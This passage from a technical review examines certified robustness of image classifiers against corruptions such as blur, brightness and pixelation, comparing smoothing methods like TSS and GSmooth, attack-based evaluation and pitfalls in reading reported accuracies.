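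Counting failures avoids this assumption but supports much weaker claims. If none of 6,000 copies fails, the failure probability is below about 0.12% with 99.9% confidence. Showing that the probability is below $10^{-4}$ with the same confidence takes about 69,000 copies without a failure. The assumption about $Z$ is what allows Pautov and colleagues to use fewer samples, which they present as an advantage over counting.

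Pautov and colleagues report that for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under scaling and brightness changes, 10.4% of images passed at $10^{-10}$, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every grid setting. At least one certified image therefore failed at a tested setting. The failure may lie in a part of the range that random draws almost never reach, or the bound may be wrong. They leave worst-case analysis to future work.

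*PROVEN* (2018) builds on deterministic verifiers and certifies larger pixel changes than worst-case analysis does by accepting 99.99% confidence instead of certainty. In that comparison, the noise varies independently across pixels, so thousands of changes rarely all act in the harmful direction. A blur with a single severity has no independent changes to offset one another, so the same gain is unlikely there.

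The next table compares the guarantees.

| Method | Corruption | Dataset | Strength of the guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration of widths | Pixelation to no less than half the width | CIFAR-10 (calculated, not tested) | Exact for all 17 pictures | The software resizes images in the same way |
| VeriVis | Average blur, brightness, contrast and others | ImageNet | Exact for every listed picture | Pixel values and positions are whole numbers |
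| Parameterised kernels | Box blur, motion blur, sharpening | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Worst case over all mixtures | The corruption is a mixture of the sharp and altered pictures |
| Learned set with smoothing | 12 standard corruptions | CIFAR-10 | Worst case over the learned set, with a small sampling error | The generator reproduces the real corruption |
| Verifier applied to a generator | Shear | MNIST | Worst case over the learned set | The generator reproduces the real change |
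| Random severities | Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast and others | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Nearly all severities, not the worst case | Severities follow the sampled distribution, and rare failures do not distort the estimate |

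## Testing a certified defence and reading its results

A certified accuracy depends on a proof, its assumptions and the code that implements it, and a fault in any of these can make the figure too high. An evaluator can look for these faults by attacking the classifier within the range that its certificate covers. The evaluator can then use a standard benchmark to measure the classifier's accuracy on corruptions that the certificate does not cover.

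The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the corruption, the range of its parameter and the units before running anything.
2. Choose the test images at random and use the same ones in steps 3 and 4. Measure the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier and of an ordinary network with the same architecture.
3. Certify each image and report the share with the right label and a radius that covers the range.
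4. Attack both classifiers within that range.
5. Run both on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C and report each corruption separately.

A certified classifier can be less accurate under attack than an ordinary network. When Li and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers by enlarging or shrinking the images by up to 30%, their smoothed classifier was 36.4% accurate, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary network. They explain that scaling alone is too weak to fool even an undefended network, while smoothing lowers clean accuracy (here from 74.4% to 50.8%). Someone who needs correct labels more than a proof would do better with the ordinary network, at least against these attacks.

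### Attacks on corruption parameters

The attacker can choose any parameter value within the range, for example any blur variance up to 16, but cannot change individual pixels. The search therefore has only as many dimensions as the corruption has parameters.

The simplest attack draws parameters at random. Suppose a classifier mislabels the fire engine only at blur radii between 6.65 and 6.75, which is 1.25% of the range from 0 to 8. A hundred random draws have a 28% chance of missing this window, and a 99% chance of finding it takes about 370 draws. A grid with steps of 0.1 finds it in 81 tests. But with four parameters, 81 values for each would give about 43 million combinations per image.

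A gradient search scales better. It works like projected gradient descent (PGD) for pixel noise, but it adjusts the severity $s$ instead of the pixels. A smoothed classifier alters every image at random, so the gradient differs from one draw to the next. The attacker averages it over $m$ draws, a technique called expectation over transformation:

$$s\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_S\Big[\,s+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_s L\big(c(c(x,s),\varepsilon_j),\,y\big)\Big)\Big].$$

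Here $\varepsilon_j$ is the random severity that the defence adds in draw $j$, and $\Pi_S$ returns $s$ to the permitted range. With 100 draws, the random error in the gradient is a tenth as large as with one draw.

Gradient search doesn't work for pixelation or the standard defocus disc. Both change the picture only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search never moves. An attacker could calculate gradients through a smooth approximation of the corruption, such as GSmooth's surrogate network, but trying all 17 pixelated widths or all 13 discs is simpler.

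The smoothed classifier needs many random copies of an image to choose a label, so each prediction takes many network runs. Testing 100 severities with 1,000 copies each takes 100,000 runs, as many as TSS uses to certify an image against blur. If two labels are nearly tied, a limited number of copies can also produce the wrong label by chance, so the evaluator should repeat any apparent failure with new copies.

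Li and colleagues tested with random draws and two adaptive attacks, PGD and a search they call Random+. For the adaptive attacks, they report the lower of the two accuracies.

| Change and dataset | TSS certified | TSS, random draws | TSS, adaptive | Ordinary network, random draws | Ordinary network, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, MNIST, variance up to 36 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
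| Gaussian blur, CIFAR-10, variance up to 16 | 63.6% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet, variance up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10, ±40% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| Brightness and contrast, CIFAR-10, ±40% each | 82.4% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 21.0% | 9.6% |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 5.6% |

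For blur, which has one parameter, the adaptive attacks found almost no errors that random draws had missed. When brightness and contrast could vary together, they found many more in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's 3.4% accuracy under blur is below the 10% expected from guessing because an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every severity the attack tries.

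In two rows, random draws did slightly better than the adaptive attacks, though on CIFAR-10 brightness the difference is one image out of 500. An evaluator should therefore run both kinds of attack and count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. Random attacks can also give different results from run to run. For an ordinary ImageNet network under random brightness changes, Li and colleagues give 21.8% in the text and 19.6% in the table, possibly because the draws differed.

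### What a small gap shows

Hao and colleagues attacked GSmooth on CIFAR-10 using PGD with expectation over transformation.

| Corruption | Ordinary network under attack | GSmooth under attack | GSmooth certified | Gap between the GSmooth figures, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 3.4% | 68.1% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
| Translation | 4.2% | 87.5% | 82.2% | 5.3 |
| Brightness and contrast | 9.6% | 85.9% | 82.5% | 3.4 |
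| Rotation | 65.4% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 2.8 |
| Rotational blur | 33.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 5.3 |
| Defocus blur | 16.6% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 0.5 |
| Pixelation | 38.2% | 49.2% | 45.3% | 3.9 |

The paper calls the third row "brightness", but the row's certified accuracy matches the entry for brightness and contrast in the main results. The first four figures for the ordinary network are identical to those Li and colleagues report under adaptive attack, so they probably come from that earlier paper. Zoom blur is missing, so there is no accuracy under attack to compare with its certified accuracy of 44.6%.

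GSmooth improves accuracy under attack by about 65 points for Gaussian blur, 11 for pixelation and 9 for defocus blur. The inner noise that GSmooth adds for non-resolvable corruptions is a likelier cause of the weak defocus result than loss of detail in the pictures, since Gaussian blur doesn't need this noise. Loss of detail is an unlikely cause because, if the defocus limit of 5 is a disc radius, the strongest defocus blur spreads light less than the strongest Gaussian blur, which is comparable to a disc of radius 8. As one would expect, the ordinary network does better on defocus blur than on Gaussian blur, but GSmooth does much worse.

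If the proof is valid, the true worst-case accuracy for defocus blur is between 25.0% and 25.5%. The narrow gap then means that the proof misses few robust images and the attack misses few failures, since either kind of miss would widen it.

A narrow gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is much less informative if the proof may be wrong. In an invented example, a faulty method certifies 45 of 100 photographs, although the classifier withstands the full range of blur on only 40. A weak attack leaves 48 correctly classified, so the gap is only three points, yet at least five certificates are false. A stronger attack would lower that count to 40, below the certified 45, and expose the fault.

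Hao and colleagues conclude from their results that the certified bound is tight, but this follows only if the bound is valid. Li and colleagues write that the ordering of certified and attacked accuracy verifies that their certification is valid. This claim is too strong for the same reason.

The strength of the attack matters more for GSmooth, whose proof depends on the surrogate's accuracy and on a search for $M^*$. Hao and colleagues do not report how many steps or restarts the attack used, or whether its gradients passed through the real corruption or the surrogate. For pixelation and defocus blur, testing the smoothed classifier on every possible corrupted version of a picture would leave only the sampling error in its votes.

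Comparing totals can also hide false certificates. Suppose an attack succeeds on ten certified images but fails on 30 uncertified ones. Accuracy under attack is then 20 images higher than certified accuracy, and nothing looks wrong. The evaluator should report how many certified images the attack succeeded on. If the error probability is 0.1% per image, 500 certificates should include at most 0.5 false ones on average. One confirmed failure could be chance, but three or more would have a probability below 2% and would suggest a mistake in the proof or the code.

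### Results on the corruption benchmarks

Li and colleagues also tested TSS on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at severity 5, using the classifiers trained for blur, translation, brightness and contrast together.

| Test | Ordinary network | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| Certified against the four changes, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 58.2% |
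| Certified against the four changes, ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, TSS was slightly more accurate than AugMix. On ImageNet-C, it was more accurate than the ordinary network but less accurate than AugMix, again partly because of its low clean accuracy. Relative to clean accuracy on 500 images, the ordinary ImageNet network lost about 56 points under corruption and TSS lost about 40, but TSS started 13 points lower.

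The benchmark corruptions are only partly "unforeseen", as Li and colleagues call them. Brightness and contrast changes appear in both the benchmark and the TSS training, and the Gaussian blur used in training resembles the benchmark's defocus blur. This overlap could account for TSS's 1.8-point lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C. Separate results for the noise and weather corruptions would be better evidence of how TSS handles unfamiliar corruptions.

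Hao and colleagues report results for six CIFAR-10-C corruptions:

| Corruption | GSmooth | TSS | AugMix | GSmooth's lead over AugMix, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 76.0% | 50.9% | 25.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0% | 75.8% | 67.4% | 8.6 |
| Zoom blur | 77.1% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 6.3 |
| Defocus blur | 76.8% | 75.6% | 72.2% | 4.6 |
| Motion blur | 70.5% | 70.2% | 68.6% | 1.9 |
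| Brightness | 72.1% | 71.8% | 82.4% | −10.3 |

GSmooth beats AugMix on five of the six corruptions, by almost 26 points on pixelation, but is about ten points worse on brightness. It never leads TSS by more than two points. So on these mild corruptions, the surrogate network adds little benefit over smoothing with simple transformations.

The smoothed classifiers score about the same on Gaussian blur, defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation. In Li and colleagues' tests, the TSS classifier smoothed for blur had a clean accuracy of 76.2%. If Hao and colleagues used a similar one, its accuracy barely fell under these four corruptions. Smoothing would then have reduced accuracy on all images while making the classifier almost insensitive to blur. This would help on pixelation, where AugMix makes many errors, but hurt on brightness, where AugMix makes few.

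Hao and colleagues say they selected deterministic corruptions, but they left out contrast and JPEG compression, which are deterministic, and included motion blur, which has a random direction. The table covers four kinds of blur and no noise, fog or contrast, so it cannot show how GSmooth would rank on the whole benchmark.

The six figures for the AugMix baseline average 68.7%. In the studies by Mintun and colleagues and by Kireev and colleagues, networks trained with AugMix reached almost 89% on CIFAR-10-C. Those results cover 15 corruptions at all five severities, while Li and colleagues' 65.6% is for severity 5 alone. Hao and colleagues don't say which severity or which AugMix network they used. The low AugMix score on pixelation suggests severity 5, since even the ordinary network tested by Yin and colleagues averaged 73.2% on pixelation over all severities.

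Severity alone can't explain the brightness score, however. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 96.3% and averaged 94.9% over the five brightness levels. If brightening never raised its accuracy above the clean figure, its accuracy at severity 5 was at least

$$5\times94.9\%-4\times96.3\%=89.3\%.$$

AugMix scores only 82.4% in the GSmooth comparison, so the underlying network was probably less accurate to begin with. Hao and colleagues say they kept the architecture used by Li and colleagues, whose ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 88.6%. Using this architecture for every method makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how GSmooth would compare with the best available AugMix network.

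Two AugMix figures also equal certified accuracies for similar corruptions elsewhere in the same paper: 67.4%, GSmooth's result for Gaussian blur, and 82.4%, the TSS result for brightness and contrast. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and rerunning the baseline would show which.

GSmooth has an accuracy of 76.8% on defocus blur in CIFAR-10-C, but its certified accuracy for defocus blur is only 25.0%. Hao and colleagues explain that accuracy is higher on benchmark corruptions than under attack because the corruptions are random and not aimed at a particular model. Defocus blur has no random element, so the range of blur radii probably matters more. The benchmark stops at a disc radius of 1.5 pixels, while the certificate probably extends to 5.

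### Smoothing with pixel noise on corrupted images

Ordinary randomized smoothing guarantees a label only against small pixel changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 norm below 127/255 (about 0.5).

Sun, Mehra and colleagues, in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, examined what happens to these guarantees when the test image is already corrupted. They took a foggy picture, for example, and certified it against small additional pixel changes. Such a certificate doesn't guarantee that fog leaves the label unchanged. Their measure was the average certified radius,

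$$\text{ACR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(x_i)\cdot\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the smoothed classifier $g$ returns the correct label and 0 otherwise. The ACR falls if the classifier makes more mistakes or if its guarantees get smaller. Halving every radius has the same effect as mislabelling half of the images when all radii are equal, so an evaluator should also report accuracy.

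They divided the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions into three groups by spatial frequency:

- high: the three noise types, pixelation and JPEG compression;
- middle: the four blurs and elastic transformation;
- low: brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

They tested three ways of training the base classifier. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images, one combines such noise with adversarial training (SmoothAdv), and one directly rewards larger certified radii (MACER). For all three, the average certified radius (ACR) fell most sharply on the low-frequency group. The largest drop from clean images to severity 5 was 54%. SmoothAdv and MACER gave larger radii on clean images but did not remove this weakness.

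This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that training on noise makes networks less robust to fog and contrast.

Sun and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions are not simply too difficult, because networks trained for robustness without certificates remained accurate on all three groups. However, accuracy doesn't show how large a certified radius can be. Reducing contrast to 40% reduces the distance between two pictures of the same average colour to 40% of its original value. If the pictures belong to different classes and the classifier labels both correctly, their certified regions cannot overlap, so their radii cannot add up to more than this shorter distance. Some loss of radius under reduced contrast may therefore be unavoidable with any training method.

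Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by adding one wave pattern at a time, as Yin and colleagues had done, which leaves the distances between pictures unchanged. The ACR was still below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies with all three training methods, and much higher for high frequencies. Lower contrast therefore does not fully explain the weakness.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, FourierMix, alters the strength of every frequency in a training image by a similar proportion and slightly shifts the position of its waves. Training also penalises the model for giving different predictions on altered copies of the same image. They report larger certified radii across the whole frequency range. They also found that test-time adaptation did not help certified defences. Sun and colleagues built additional test sets, each covering one part of the frequency range, because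 existing benchmarks are biased towards some frequencies.

### Traps in comparing certified results

TSS and GSmooth report their limits for Gaussian blur in different units. On CIFAR-10, TSS gives a squared radius of 16 and GSmooth gives a radius of 4, which are the same strength because $\sqrt{16}=4$. A reader who overlooked the square would think that TSS covers a blur four times as strong. On MNIST, the corresponding limits are 36 and 6.

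The standard error of a certified accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the TSS result of 63.6% on 500 images, this is about 2.2 percentage points. GSmooth's 67.4% is 3.8 points higher, which is less than two standard errors of the TSS figure alone. Hao and colleagues do not state how many images they used, but they can't have used 500 throughout, because their 68.1% under attack would then be 340.5 images.

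Comparing certified and attacked accuracy on the same images is more precise. For blur on CIFAR-10, TSS's certified accuracy of 63.6% and attacked accuracy of 65.8% differ by exactly 11 images, however uncertain the accuracy on other images is.

A figure for one range of corruptions can be copied into a comparison over another. Li and colleagues list an upper limit of 49.37% on the certified accuracy of Semanify-NN, an earlier method, for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30°. Hao and colleagues list the same limit for rotations of up to 10°. A method can certify more images over a smaller range, so the limit for 30° does not apply to 10°. An evaluator comparing methods should look up each figure in its original paper.

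A certificate may cover a narrower range of corruption than the benchmark reported beside it. Li and colleagues report ImageNet-C results at severity 5 alongside the 32.8% certified accuracy against four changes together. That certificate covers Gaussian blur only up to a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels. A disc-shaped blur with the same standard deviation has a radius of 6.3 pixels, which falls between severities 3 and 4 of defocus blur in ImageNet-C. So even if the certificate applied to disc-shaped blur, it would not reach the two highest severities. The separate certificate for Gaussian blur covers stronger blur, but not the other three changes.

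Reporting results for several ranges makes such comparisons easier and shows how sharply certified accuracy falls as the range widens. When Li and colleagues widened the brightness range on ImageNet from 40% to 50%, certified accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so the 40% limit was not close to a point where the classifier breaks down.

**Mixtures.** Guarantees for two separate changes do not add up to a guarantee for both at once. The following CIFAR-10 results from Li and colleagues show what happens as an attacker gains more freedom:

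| Permitted changes | TSS certified | TSS under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| The same, with brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 68.2% | 9.0% |
| The same, with pixel noise of ℓ2 norm up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 64.0% | 0.4% |

The last row adds pixel changes that a person would hardly notice, yet the ordinary network's accuracy falls almost to zero. TSS keeps most of its certified accuracy because each row has its own certificate for the combined changes. GSmooth's certificates for defocus blur and pixelation cover one corruption at a time, so neither guarantees the label of an image with both.
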